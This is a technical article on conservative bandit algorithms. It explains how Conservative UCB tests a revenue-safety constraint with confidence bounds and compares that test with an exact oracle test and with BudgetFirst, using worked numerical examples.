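# Conservative bandit algorithms: what it costs to test safety with confidence bounds instead of exact values

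## The conservative bandit problem and its budget

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and collects a random reward from it. The learner does not know each arm's average reward and sees only the reward it collects. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the examples of a news site choosing which headline to show the next visitor and a doctor choosing among treatments for the next patient.

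In a conservative bandit problem, one arm is a trusted baseline, and the learner's total reward must never fall below a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned over the same rounds. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem in this form. In the paper's main version, this safety condition applies to average rewards, which the learner does not yet know, so it must stay within the limit without being able to calculate exactly how close it is.

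### Regret, confidence intervals and the UCB rule

The arms are numbered 0 to K. Arm i has a fixed mean reward μ_i between 0 and 1, and each play returns that mean plus random noise. The gap Δ_i is the best arm's mean minus μ_i. If the learner has played arm i T_i times in n rounds, its regret is the sum of T_i Δ_i over all arms, which is the reward lost by not always playing the best arm. This definition, which Wu and colleagues call pseudo-regret, ignores the noise in the rewards. In expectation, it equals the regret computed from the rewards themselves.

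The arms in their simulations serve as a running example. The baseline, arm 0, has mean 0.5, one alternative has mean 0.6, and the other three have mean 0.4. The gaps are therefore 0.1 for the baseline, zero for the best arm and 0.2 for each of the other three. A learner that plays only the baseline has a regret of 1,000 after 10,000 rounds, and its regret keeps growing at the same rate. To do better, it must explore, which means playing arms that may be worse than the baseline.

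How much the learner must explore depends on how precisely it has estimated each arm's mean reward. After T plays of an arm, the confidence interval for its true mean runs from the average observed reward minus √(L/T) to that average plus √(L/T), where L is a logarithmic factor that grows as the permitted probability of error, δ, shrinks. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins takes L = 2 log n, and all the intervals then contain their true means with probability at least 1 − 2/n². With n = 10,000, L ≈ 18.4. The interval extends 0.43 to either side of the average after 100 plays and still 0.14 after 1,000, because halving the width takes four times as many plays.

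The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule plays the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. An arm can have a high upper end because its rewards have been high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and both are reasons to play it. Suppose all intervals hold and the rule picks arm i. Arm i's upper end is then at least the best arm's upper end, which is at least the best mean. It is also at most μ_i + 2√(L/T_i), so Δ_i ≤ 2√(L/T_i). The rule therefore stops picking arm i after roughly 4L/Δ_i² plays, which add about 4L/Δ_i to the regret. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that essentially this proof covers a whole family of UCB algorithms, including those for linear rewards with finitely many arms. The only probabilistic step is showing that the intervals hold.

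In the running example, UCB's regret bound is about 1,840 after 10,000 rounds and about 2,760 after a million. Always playing the baseline would lose 1,000 and 100,000 over the same periods. UCB is therefore much better in the long run, but at 10,000 rounds its guarantee is worse than the loss from never exploring. UCB may well do better than this worst-case bound, but nothing in the rule limits losses in the early rounds.

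### The constraint

Wu and colleagues motivate their constraint with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small amount from every click on its website. The manager suspects that another page design would earn more and wants a bandit algorithm to find it, but Zonlex cannot afford to be more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Companies usually handle this with an A/B test on a small part of the traffic, say a tenth. That caps the loss, but when the two best designs are nearly equal, the test may take too long to separate them, and stopping it early gives up the possible gain.

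Write m_s for the mean reward of the arm played in round s. The conservative constraint is

m_1 + m_2 + … + m_t ≥ (1−α) μ_0 t, for every round t.

The parameter α is the allowed loss, the fraction of the baseline's cumulative reward that the learner may give up. For Zonlex, α is 0.1. A small α keeps the learner close to the baseline.

The constraint must hold for every round because a company that runs out of money in March can't be rescued by a surplus in December. An algorithm that Tor Lattimore, one of the paper's four authors, published the year before could meet a return constraint at a final round chosen in advance, but it explored too much at the start to meet the constraint in every round.

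The constraint is cumulative, so a poor round is acceptable if earlier rounds earned enough reward to offset it. Some later work uses a stricter, stage-wise constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the mean reward in each round to be at least (1−α) times the baseline's. Under that rule, a learner with α = 0.1 could never play an arm of mean 0.4 against a baseline of 0.5, however well it had done before. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni et al., 2016) keeps the cumulative constraint and applies it to rewards that are linear in known features of each action, where the baseline's reward can change from round to round.

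### The budget and its arithmetic

Subtract the right-hand side of the constraint from the left and the result is the budget:

budget after t rounds = m_1 + m_2 + … + m_t − (1−α) μ_0 t.

The constraint holds as long as the budget is not negative. Wu and colleagues draw the budget as the vertical distance between the learner's cumulative reward and a straight line that rises by (1−α)μ_0 each round. Playing arm i changes the budget by μ_i − (1−α)μ_0. Playing the baseline adds αμ_0, which is positive if μ_0 is. An arm with a mean below (1−α)μ_0 reduces the budget, and an arm better than the baseline adds more than the baseline does.

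With μ_0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the line rises by 0.45 per round. The arms of the running example compare as follows.

| Arm played | Mean reward | Change in budget | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | +0.05 | 0.1 |
| Better arm | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Poor arm | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.2 |

The budget starts at zero, so a learner that opens with a poor arm breaks the constraint in round one. It has to play the baseline first. Each baseline play adds enough to the budget for one play of a poor arm, and each play of the better arm adds enough for three. Playing an arm that returned nothing would reduce the budget by 0.45, which is as much as nine baseline plays add.

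The table also shows that the budget compares each arm with 0.45, while the regret compares it with 0.6. An arm of mean 0.47 is worse than the baseline, but it adds 0.02 to the budget on every play, so a learner could play it forever without breaking the constraint. The baseline is safe for the budget but adds 0.1 to the regret on every play. Safety increases regret in this problem because the arm that restores the budget is usually not the best one.

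The total regret from a poor play and the baseline plays needed to allow it rises steeply as α falls. At α = 0.1, one baseline play is enough, and the total is 0.3. At α = 0.01, the line rises by 0.495 a round, so a baseline play adds only 0.005 to the budget and a poor play removes 0.095. The learner then needs 19 baseline plays for each poor one, and the total is 2.1. At α = 0.2, the poor arm is exactly on the line and needs no baseline plays.

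A budget can also start above zero. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) adds a starting reserve R_0 to the sum. With R_0 = 0.5, the learner in the example could play a poor arm ten times before its first baseline play. Setting R_0 = 0 restores the original constraint, which applies from here on.

### Three readings of the constraint

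The inequality above uses the means of the arms played. Its left-hand side is still random, because the learner's choice of arms depends on random rewards, so we also have to specify in what sense the inequality must hold.

Wu and colleagues mostly use a high-probability constraint, which requires the inequality to hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1−δ.

They also treat a constraint in expectation, under which the average of m_1 + … + m_t over all possible runs must reach (1−α)μ_0 t. This is weaker because individual runs can fall short. If the budget at some round is +1 in half of all runs and −1 in the other half, the constraint in expectation holds even though half the runs are in breach. A learner that can meet the high-probability version can meet this one by setting δ = 1/n and replacing α with the slightly stricter α′ = (α−δ)/(1−δ). In the runs where the intervals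 hold, which have probability at least 1−δ, the summed means are at least (1−α′)μ_0 t. In the remaining runs they are at least zero, because no mean is negative. The average is therefore at least (1−δ)(1−α′)μ_0 t, which equals (1−α)μ_0 t. For α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, α′ is 0.0999, only slightly stricter than α.

A third reading of the constraint uses the rewards the learner has received instead of the means. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, require that the received total never drop below (1−α)μ_0 t, with certainty. They give the example of a start-up in debt that cannot accept any probability of missing its basic earnings. Any new arm might give zero reward on its next play, so in the running example the learner must play the baseline nine times before it tries anything else, however good the other arms are.

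This reading also needs an assumption about the baseline. If the baseline's reward were 1 or 0 with equal chance, a learner that played only the baseline would fall below the required reward after the first round half of the time, through bad luck alone. Du and colleagues instead assume that the baseline gives a known constant reward, and note that a random reward within a known positive interval would also work. The noise is one reason to prefer means. Wu and colleagues make this point about regret, where a bound that leaves out the reward noise can reflect the risk taken by exploring without the variance of the rewards swamping it.

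### Why the learner cannot see its budget

Under the received-reward reading, the learner can keep its accounts exactly. It knows every payment it has collected, and with a known baseline it knows the line as well. The same is true in Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, where the goal is to identify the best arm rather than to keep regret low. There each round charges μ_0 minus the received reward to a fixed allowance, and a lucky payment refills it. The charges are noisy, but the learner observes every one of them. (Knowing the baseline's side is essential. In the first, general form of their constraint, Wu and colleagues compare received rewards with what the baseline would have paid in the same rounds, and nobody observes that while another arm is being played.)

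When the constraint is on mean rewards, the total reward received does not have to stay above the line. Suppose a learner plays a poor arm 100 times, and each play gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The true budget falls by exactly 5. The total received has an expected value of 40 and a standard deviation of about 4.9. In roughly 13% of runs it exceeds 45, and a learner that calculated its budget from received rewards would record a gain. Bad luck can also make a positive budget look negative. Cheng states explicitly that the constraint concerns conditional means, and that received rewards may dip below the line without violating it. Averaging over runs does not help the learner either, because it has only one run and the average still depends on the unknown means.

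Part of the budget is nevertheless certain. Sorting the rounds by arm gives

budget = αμ_0 T_0 + the sum over the other arms of T_i (μ_i − (1−α)μ_0).

The learner counts its plays, so it knows every T_i. Wu and colleagues at first assume that it also knows μ_0, which is reasonable for an option that has been in use for years. The contribution of the baseline plays is then exact, and the only uncertainty is in the means of the other arms. The learner has only confidence intervals for those means, so their algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a lower confidence bound on the budget.

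## The confidence-bound safety test in Conservative UCB

Conservative UCB (CUCB) runs the ordinary UCB rule and adds one check before each play. The learner starts with the baseline's mean μ_0, the allowed loss α, the permitted error probability δ and a function ψ that sets the width of the confidence intervals. Each round t has four steps.

1. For every arm except the baseline, take the average observed reward and go √(ψ(T_i)/T_i) to either side of it, where T_i counts the plays of arm i before this round. Call the lower end λ_i, and set it to zero if it comes out negative. Both ends of the baseline's interval equal μ_0.
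2. Find the arm with the highest upper end. This is the UCB arm, J.
3. Compute ξ_t, a lower bound on the budget that would result from playing J now.
4. If ξ_t ≥ 0, play J. Otherwise play the baseline.

CUCB doesn't consider safety in the second step or what the learner might gain from a play in the fourth. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) describes the same two-step pattern in the linear version of the algorithm. When J fails the test, CUCB doesn't look for a safer runner-up, although a learner could.

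The width formula divides by zero for an arm the learner has never played. *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), which implements CUCB as a comparison for its own algorithm, gives such an arm the interval from 0 to 1. This interval always contains the arm's mean, since means lie between 0 and 1.

### The lower bound on the budget

With the past plays sorted by arm, the quantity in the test is

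ξ_t = μ_0 T_0 + (T_1 λ_1 + … + T_K λ_K) + λ_J − (1−α) μ_0 t.

The first term is the reward from past baseline plays, which the learner knows exactly. The sum in brackets counts each past play of another arm at that arm's lower bound. The next term is the proposed play, also counted at its lower bound, and the last term is the reward that the constraint requires after t rounds. Replacing each λ with the corresponding true mean gives the true budget after playing J.

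Conservative UCB assumes that no mean is negative, so it can set negative lower bounds to zero. Playing an unknown arm then reduces the margin over the required reward by at most (1−α)μ_0, the amount by which that requirement rises each round. Without this step, an arm with a single play and a width of 4 would have a lower bound near −4, and the learner would need dozens of baseline plays to offset a loss that cannot happen.

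In the running example (μ_0 = 0.5, α = 0.1), that amount is 0.45. In round 1 the UCB rule proposes an untried arm, but ξ_1 is −0.45, so the learner plays the baseline. Each baseline play raises ξ by 0.05, so ξ_10 is zero and the learner first tries a new arm in round 10. One observation leaves that arm's lower bound at zero, so ξ_11 is −0.45 again and nine more baseline plays follow. This ten-round cycle repeats until some arm has a positive lower bound.

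In CUCB, an arm's interval depends only on its own plays, so while the learner plays the baseline, all the other intervals stay the same and the UCB rule keeps proposing the same arm. Each baseline play therefore raises the bound by exactly αμ_0. If ξ_t = −x, the learner needs x/(αμ_0) baseline plays, rounded up, before the proposed arm passes the test. In the implementation by Hu and colleagues, the width contains the logarithm of the round number, so the intervals of idle arms slowly widen during a run of baseline plays, which slightly offsets the rise in the bound.

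CUCB values all past plays of an arm at the arm's current lower bound, including plays made when there was much less data. Suppose the better arm has an average of 0.6 after 100 plays and a lower bound of 0.184 (with the narrower of the two width functions below). Those 100 plays then count for 18.4 in ξ_t. If the average is still 0.6 after 1,000 plays, the lower bound is 0.467, and the first 100 plays count for 46.7. If the learner instead fixed each play's value at the time of the play, the first 48 plays of this arm would always count for zero.

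In simulations with linear rewards and an unknown baseline, Cheng compares keeping the estimated values of past plays fixed with revising them as data arrives. In one setting, where all the initial data came from the baseline, the learner with fixed values fell back on the baseline in 91.8% of rounds, compared with 12.1% for the learner that revised them. These percentages come from a different reward model than CUCB's, but the cause is the same. Pessimistic early estimates continue to count in the safety test unless later data can correct them.

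Revaluing can also make the bound worse. If the next 20 plays of the better arm average only 0.3, its overall average falls to 0.55 and its lower bound drops from 0.184 to 0.170, even though it now has more data. Cheng's algorithm therefore keeps the larger of the new bound and the old one carried forward. CUCB doesn't do this, but it could safely keep each arm's highest lower bound so far, because old bounds remain valid when all the intervals hold.

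### Two width functions

The intervals must hold for every arm after any number of plays. A formula for a fixed sample size is not enough, because the learner decides how often to play an arm based on the rewards. Garivier (2013), in *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications*, treats this dependence as the central difficulty in estimating the value of a bandit arm.

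Wu and colleagues give two choices of ψ. The simple one is

ψ(s) = 2 log(K s³/δ),

where s is the number of plays. They assume 1-subgaussian noise, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of s rewards then misses the true mean by more than √(ψ(s)/s) with probability at most 2e^(−ψ(s)/2), which is 2δ/(K s³). A union bound adds up these probabilities over all K arms and all s = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The factor s³ keeps the infinite sum finite.

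The sum is about 2.4δ, while the paper claims δ. Replacing K with 2.5K inside the logarithm corrects this and adds less than 2 to ψ. Rewards between 0 and 1 don't need the correction, because Hoeffding's inequality is much stronger for them and the printed formula is more than large enough.

The union bound is loose because it treats each number of plays as a separate chance of failure, although an average over 1,000 plays hardly differs from one over 1,001. Garivier uses a technique called peeling, which divides the possible numbers of plays into slices that grow by a constant factor and bounds the probability of failure once per slice. If each slice is twice as long as the one before, the numbers from 1 to 10,000 fall into 14 slices. Covering all n sample sizes at once then multiplies the bound on the failure probability by a factor that grows with log n, rather than by n as the union bound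 does.

The second choice, equation 9 in the paper, builds on this analysis. With ζ = K/δ, it is

ψ(s) = log max{3, log ζ} + log(2e²ζ) + [ζ(1 + log ζ) / ((ζ−1) log ζ)] · log log(1+s).

The number of plays now appears only inside a double logarithm, so ψ barely grows as data accumulate. For the running example with K = 4 and δ = 1/10,000, the two formulas give these distances from the average to either end of the interval:

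| Plays of the arm | Simple union bound | Equation 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.087 | 0.043 |

The difference most affects how soon an arm's lower bound becomes positive. For an arm whose average is 0.6, this takes 48 plays under equation 9 and 142 under the simple formula. Until then, each play of the arm lowers ξ_t by the full 0.45.

Equation 9 also seems to be missing a factor of 2 inside the square root. Garivier's bound divides the squared error by 2σ² for noise with variance σ², which gives a width of √(2ψ/T) for 1-subgaussian noise. With the 2 included, the width at 1,000 plays would be 0.19, still less than the simple formula's 0.25. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4, so the printed width is again more than sufficient. Neither slip affects the algorithm's design, but a user with noisier rewards should correct the constants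 before relying on the stated δ.

### Why passing the test is enough

Suppose every interval contains its true mean in every round. Then λ_i ≤ μ_i for every arm, including arms whose lower bound the learner has set to zero, since μ_i ≥ 0. In ξ_t, each past play and the proposed play are counted at no more than their true means, baseline plays are counted exactly, and the correct requirement is subtracted. So ξ_t is never more than the true budget that would result from playing J.

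The constraint holds after every round, by induction. The budget starts at zero. If the test passes in round t, the learner plays J and the true budget is at least ξ_t, which is nonnegative. If the test fails, the learner plays the baseline, which adds αμ_0 to a budget that was already nonnegative.

The second case matters because ξ_t can fall below zero after earlier tests have passed, for instance when an arm's average drops. When this happens, the learner can no longer prove that another exploratory play is safe, but it has not broken the constraint. It can still play the baseline, which does not require a proof of safety.

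A play can fail the test even when it is safe. Suppose the arm the learner tried in round 10 of the example was poor, with mean 0.4. The true budget is then 0.40, and a second poor play would leave 0.35, but the test computes −0.45 and rejects the play.

The argument requires only that the learner's bounds hold, regardless of how it obtained them. For example, some rewards arrive late in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. They compute each λ_i from the rewards that have arrived and multiply it by the total number of plays, including those still waiting for a reward. This would still be safe if the means were fixed. But their experiment draws new means for every arm in each of 500 blocks of time, so an average over past blocks no longer estimates the current mean and the proof does not apply.

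### What δ controls

The error probability δ enters the algorithm only through ψ. With probability at least 1−δ, all the confidence intervals hold, and then both the safety guarantee and CUCB's regret bound hold in every round. Otherwise, the learner may break the safety constraint, and the algorithm does not detect it.

The confidence interval widens slowly as δ shrinks because ψ depends on the logarithm of δ. In the example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 makes the guarantee 500 times less likely to fail and, under equation 9, widens the interval after 1,000 plays by 27%, from 0.105 to 0.133.

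This is why Wu and colleagues can convert the guarantee into one in expectation with little added regret, by running the same algorithm with δ = 1/n and the stricter α′ from the previous section. The runs in which the intervals fail add at most 1 to the expected regret, because each has regret at most n and their total probability is at most 1/n. The logarithmic factor L becomes of order log(nK).

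The conversion requires α > 1/n. If α is at least c/n for some c > 1, then α′ is at least (1−1/c)α. With α = 2/n, α′ is only about half of α, but a learner with so small an allowance could hardly explore anyway. Setting δ = 1/n also requires choosing the number of rounds in advance, which the high-probability version does not.

### BudgetFirst

A learner can also meet the constraint without testing each play. The fictional company Zonlex, which plans five years ahead, could show its current page until it has earned enough to satisfy the constraint for the whole period, even if it earned nothing afterward. At α = 0.1, this takes 90% of the period, so exploration begins after four and a half years.

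Wu and colleagues analyse a less extreme version, which they call BudgetFirst. The learner plays the baseline for t_0 rounds and then runs UCB without any further checks. UCB has a worst-case regret bound R_worst, of order √(KnL), which holds whatever the gaps are. From round t_0 on, the learner's total mean reward is therefore at least μ_0 t − R_worst, because the best arm is at least as good as the baseline. The constraint holds if

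μ_0 t − R_worst ≥ (1−α) μ_0 t for all t ≥ t_0,

which requires t_0 = R_worst/(αμ_0).

Each of these baseline plays adds Δ_0 to the regret, so the guarantee for BudgetFirst is

R_worst + t_0 Δ_0 = R_worst (1 + Δ_0/(αμ_0)).

If the baseline's gap is a fixed constant, the constraint multiplies regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ_0). In the running example, Δ_0/(αμ_0) is 2, so the regret bound is three times UCB's. With α = 0.01, it would be 21 times UCB's.

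With R_worst = 2√(KnL), L from equation 9 and δ = 1/n, t_0 is about 34,000 for n = 10,000, so BudgetFirst never leaves the baseline. For n = 1,000,000, it plays the baseline for about the first 387,000 rounds, incurring a regret of 38,700. Quadrupling n roughly doubles this opening phase.

BudgetFirst incurs high regret because it fixes t_0 before seeing any data. t_0 must be large enough to cover the largest loss that UCB could suffer on any set of arms over all n rounds, even when the actual arms are easy to tell apart. BudgetFirst also doesn't count gains from arms that turn out better than the baseline. CUCB covers only the shortfall that its current confidence bounds still allow, and once it has shown that an arm is good enough, further plays of that arm raise the budget without more plays of the baseline.

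The regret theorem for CUCB therefore gives a bound of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ_0), where the second term is the regret added by the constraint. This term depends on n only through L. Without constants, the two terms in the running example are about 9,700 and 1,900 after a million rounds, and about 107,000 and 2,300 after a hundred million. Over the long run, the regret added by the constraint becomes a small part of CUCB's bound, while for BudgetFirst it remains a fixed multiple of UCB's regret.

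Building a budget in advance isn't necessarily wasteful if the learner can work out how much it needs. The core technique of *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is to calculate the necessary and sufficient budget from the baseline.

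## The exact test and what it measures

CUCB plays the baseline whenever its lower bound on the budget is negative, even when the true budget would allow the proposed play. In a simulation, the experimenter sets the arms' means and can check the true budget instead. Garcelon and colleagues compared CUCB with an oracle version that does this, which shows how much regret the lower bound adds. The oracle version computes the same confidence intervals and finds the UCB arm J in the same way, but it tests J with each arm's true mean instead of its lower bound λ. It therefore plays J whenever the true budget after that play would not be negative. It uses the true means only in this check, so it still has to learn from data which arm is best.

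Garcelon and colleagues plot the regret of UCB, CUCB and the oracle version over 10,000 rounds. The oracle version has almost the same regret as UCB, and CUCB has much more. They infer that the constraint has little effect on UCB's exploration and that CUCB's loose estimates cause most of its extra regret. This inference depends on α and the arms' means, and the paper gives neither for this plot.

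The comparison splits the total cost of safety into two differences:

CUCB − UCB = (CUCB − oracle) + (oracle − UCB),

where each name stands for that algorithm's regret. Call CUCB − oracle the estimation cost and oracle − UCB the constraint cost. In the plot, nearly all of the total is estimation cost.

### The opening rounds

In the running example, μ_0 = 0.5, α = 0.1 and there are no plays so far. If the UCB rule first proposes the arm of mean 0.6, the exact test passes in round 1, because the play would raise the budget to 0.15. If it first proposes an arm of mean 0.4, the play would lower the budget to −0.05, so the oracle version plays the baseline once and then the poor arm in round 2. CUCB counts either arm at zero and first plays it in round 10.

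The difference grows as the algorithms try the remaining arms. The table gives the number of baseline plays each algorithm needs before it has tried all four alternatives once. For the oracle version, this number depends on when it tries the better arm.

| α | Exact test, better arm first | Exact test, better arm last | Confidence-bound test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3 | 36 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 9 | 76 |
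| 0.01 | 36 | 57 | 396 |

These figures support Garcelon and colleagues. Even at α = 0.01, the exact test needs only about a tenth to a seventh of CUCB's baseline plays. But the poor arms here are only slightly worse than the baseline. If they had mean 0.1 instead of 0.4, the exact test at α = 0.1 would need 18 to 21 baseline plays, while CUCB would still need 36. CUCB treats an untried arm as if it returns nothing, so estimation accounts for a smaller share of its baseline plays when the arms' true means are closer to zero.

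The oracle version also gets these low numbers from information that no learner could have. In round 1, with a budget of zero, an arm passes the exact test only if its mean is at least 0.45, and the oracle version can check this before playing the arm. A learner using the narrower intervals from the previous section, with δ = 1/10,000, would need about 790 plays of an arm whose average stays at 0.6 before the arm's lower bound reached 0.45. If the average stayed at 0.4, the learner would need about 7,200 plays before the upper bound fell to 0.45.

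Better statistics could remove some of the loss that comes from testing safety with estimates, but not all of it, because some comes from not knowing an arm before trying it. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret (covered in a later section), which implies that every safe learner must incur some loss of this kind in the worst case.

### What the two differences compare

CUCB and the oracle version are easy to compare when the baseline's mean is known, because baseline plays don't change which arm the UCB rule proposes next. Suppose that UCB is also given μ_0 and uses the same intervals, and that for every n, the nth play of each arm returns the same reward in all three simulations. If some arm is better than the baseline, then while the intervals hold, all three algorithms play the non-baseline arms in the same order and differ only in how many baseline plays they insert.

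The oracle version never needs more baseline plays than CUCB to reach a given point in this order, because CUCB counts every play at its true mean or less. For both algorithms,

regret = UCB's regret over the non-baseline plays + Δ_0 × the number of baseline plays.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* proves a similar formula, as an upper bound, for linear rewards.

Fewer baseline plays don't always mean less regret. After four rounds of the running example, with the better arm first, the oracle version has tried every alternative and has a regret of 0.6, while CUCB has played the baseline four times and has a regret of 0.4. As long as the UCB rule plays the four alternatives about equally often, exploring adds an average of 0.15 to the regret per round and playing the baseline adds 0.1. The estimation cost is therefore negative at first, even though the oracle version is much closer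 to finding the best arm. It becomes positive only once the oracle version has played the best arm often enough to make up for this early exploration. In the long run, when both algorithms play the best arm almost all the time, the estimation cost settles near Δ_0 times CUCB's extra baseline plays. A simulation that stops early can understate the long-run estimation cost or give it the wrong sign.

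The oracle version can also have less regret than UCB if UCB has to learn the baseline's mean and the oracle version doesn't. Wu and colleagues found in simulations that CUCB with a known μ_0 had less regret than UCB even at α = 1, where the constraint no longer restricts anything. A learner that knows μ_0 doesn't have to explore the baseline, which accounts for about 740 of UCB's regret bound of 1,840 after 10,000 rounds in the running example. If the oracle version and UCB have nearly equal regret, the constraint may therefore still be adding regret that is offset by the gain from knowing μ_0. A fair measurement of the constraint's effect gives UCB the value of μ_0 too.

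When baseline plays also provide data about the other arms, or when the available arms change from round to round, the algorithms no longer explore in the same order. Cheng points out that, given the same history, a tighter test accepts every action that a looser one accepts, but that this doesn't show which of two learners will do better once they collect different data. In one of Cheng's simulations, a learner that could choose any action passing the test fell back on the baseline in 80.0% of rounds, compared with 83.8% for a learner that could play only the UCB action or the baseline. Although it fell back less often, the first learner earned slightly less reward.

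### No allowed loss

At the strictest setting, α = 0, the learner must always have earned at least as much as the baseline, and playing the baseline adds nothing to the budget.

Under the confidence-bound test, the learner never explores. The lower bound of an untried arm is zero, so ξ_t equals −μ_0 in every round.

In round 1, the exact test accepts any arm at least as good as the baseline. But if the first proposed arm is worse than the baseline, the algorithm plays the baseline in every round. Playing the baseline changes neither the budget nor the proposal, so the same arm keeps failing the test.

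In the running example, the oracle version gets stuck even if the better arm comes first. Playing that arm raises the budget to 0.1. The next untried arm has mean 0.4, so it passes the test and returns the budget to zero. The third untried arm fails, and the oracle version plays the baseline from then on. Choosing at random among the untried arms wouldn't help, since the two that remain are both worse than the baseline. With α = 0, a budget of zero means the learner has earned exactly as much as the baseline would have. The oracle version's regret is therefore 0.1 per round on average, the same as CUCB's. The estimation cost is zero, so the constraint cost accounts for the whole difference from UCB.

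Now suppose the three poor arms have mean 0.5 instead of 0.4. No arm is worse than the baseline, so every proposal passes the exact test and the oracle version behaves exactly like UCB. CUCB still never explores. The whole difference between CUCB and UCB now comes from testing safety with confidence bounds instead of exact values, although neither the algorithms nor α has changed.

The extra regret in the original example comes from CUCB's rule that the only alternative to the UCB arm is the baseline, so it isn't inherent in the constraint either. When an arm fails the exact test at a budget of zero, it must be worse than the baseline. A learner that used this result could drop the arm, try the next one and soon settle on the better arm. The oracle version can't do this, because it never uses the test's results to choose arms.

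### Three sources of slack

The estimation slack is the true budget minus the lower bound that the algorithm uses for it. It has up to three parts:

slack = [T_1(μ_1 − λ_1) + … + T_K(μ_K − λ_K)] + (μ_J − λ_J) + ((1−α)t − T_0)(U_0 − μ_0).

The square brackets contain the slack on past plays. The next term is the slack on the proposed play. The last term appears only when the learner doesn't know the baseline's mean and instead uses U_0, the upper end of its confidence interval.

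The parts for past and proposed plays change in opposite directions as data accumulate. For an arm whose mean and observed average are both 0.6, the narrower intervals give:

| Plays so far | Slack on past plays | Slack on the next play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 41.6 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 133 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 425 | 0.04 |

The slack per play shrinks roughly as 1/√T, but it applies to all T past plays, so the total slack grows roughly as √T. The arm still doesn't need ever more baseline plays, because after about 790 plays its lower bound exceeds 0.45 and its past plays add to ξ_t despite the slack.

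The oracle version removes the slack on past and proposed plays together, so Garcelon and colleagues' plot can't show how much each contributes. An intermediate learner that uses the true value of its past plays but still counts the proposed arm at its lower bound can separate the two in the opening rounds. At α = 0.1, it needs nine baseline plays before it tries its first arm, as CUCB does. If that arm is the better one, the true budget rises to 0.60 and the learner can try the other three without returning to the baseline. If the better arm comes last, the learner needs one more baseline play before each arm after the first.

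| Version of the test (α = 0.1) | Baseline plays, better arm first | Baseline plays, better arm last |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 3 |
| Past plays exact, proposed arm at its lower bound | 9 | 12 |
| CUCB | 36 | 36 |

In both cases, not knowing the proposed arm's value adds nine baseline plays. The learner needs these nine to cover the largest possible loss from the next play, but that play uses up only its actual loss. The other 24 to 27 extra baseline plays come from underestimating past plays, because CUCB still counts each new arm at zero after trying it.

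This partly supports Garcelon and colleagues' view that the problem comes from the bounds on the actions selected so far. Their revised test tightens only those bounds and keeps a lower bound for the proposed arm, so it can't remove all of the loss due to estimation in their plot. At α = 0, it would remove none, because the learner never makes a first play whose value it could estimate better. Du and colleagues' constraint on received rewards puts every learner in the same position as the intermediate learner, so that learner isn't purely hypothetical.

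Slack per play doesn't always shrink with more data. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, study a learner that sees only which of two options a user prefers. These comparisons reveal the difference between the two options' values but not their overall level, so a lower bound on total value can stay loose forever. They show that the safety test from the linear version of CUCB can then make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when the baseline is known exactly.

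Garcelon and colleagues assume a known baseline, so the third part of the slack does not appear in their plot. When the baseline is unknown, this part depends on how often the learner has played the baseline. If the learner has played only the baseline for many rounds, uncertainty about μ_0 hardly matters, because it affects the reward earned and the reward required almost equally. If the learner has played the baseline in 600 of 1,000 rounds, these effects no longer cancel. Other arms must supply the remaining 300 multiples of μ_0, so an interval extending 0.17 above the baseline's average adds about 50 to the slack.

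A careless test can add more. Cheng gives the example of two identical actions with the same unknown mean. Suppose that mean lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and α = 0.1. If the test uses 0.4 for one action and 0.6 for the other, which is the baseline, it estimates the change in the budget as 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.14. But the true change is a tenth of the common mean, which is at least 0.04. The difference of 0.18 between the estimate and this minimum comes from treating one unknown value as two.

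### A diagnostic, not an optimum

The oracle version does not make the best use of the true means. An algorithm that could also use them to choose arms would play the best arm from round 1, so it would have no regret and its budget would never fall below zero.

Operations researchers make this kind of comparison with a method called information relaxation. They give a decision-maker information it could not really have and let it choose optimally, which yields an upper bound on the value any real policy can achieve. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) notes that such bounds can be quite loose when the decision-maker has perfect information. Here, the corresponding bound is zero regret, which is correct but gives no information about how hard the problem is. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) describes how to tighten the bound by penalizing the decision-maker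 for using the extra information. An ideal penalty exactly cancels the benefit of that information, so the bound equals the value of the best real policy.

The oracle version of CUCB has no such penalty, but it doesn't choose optimally, so a learner without access to the true means can have less regret. In one of Garcelon and colleagues' linear test problems, algorithms with a different rule for choosing arms did. Garcelon and colleagues explain that the oracle version is an oracle only relative to algorithms that choose between the UCB arm and the baseline. When the UCB arm fails the test, it plays the baseline even if the data already show that another arm is better.

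With a known baseline and the same UCB rule, no test based on valid lower bounds can reach a given point in CUCB's exploration order with fewer baseline plays than the exact test. The oracle version therefore shows the most a tighter test could achieve on a particular set of arms if nothing else in the algorithm changed.

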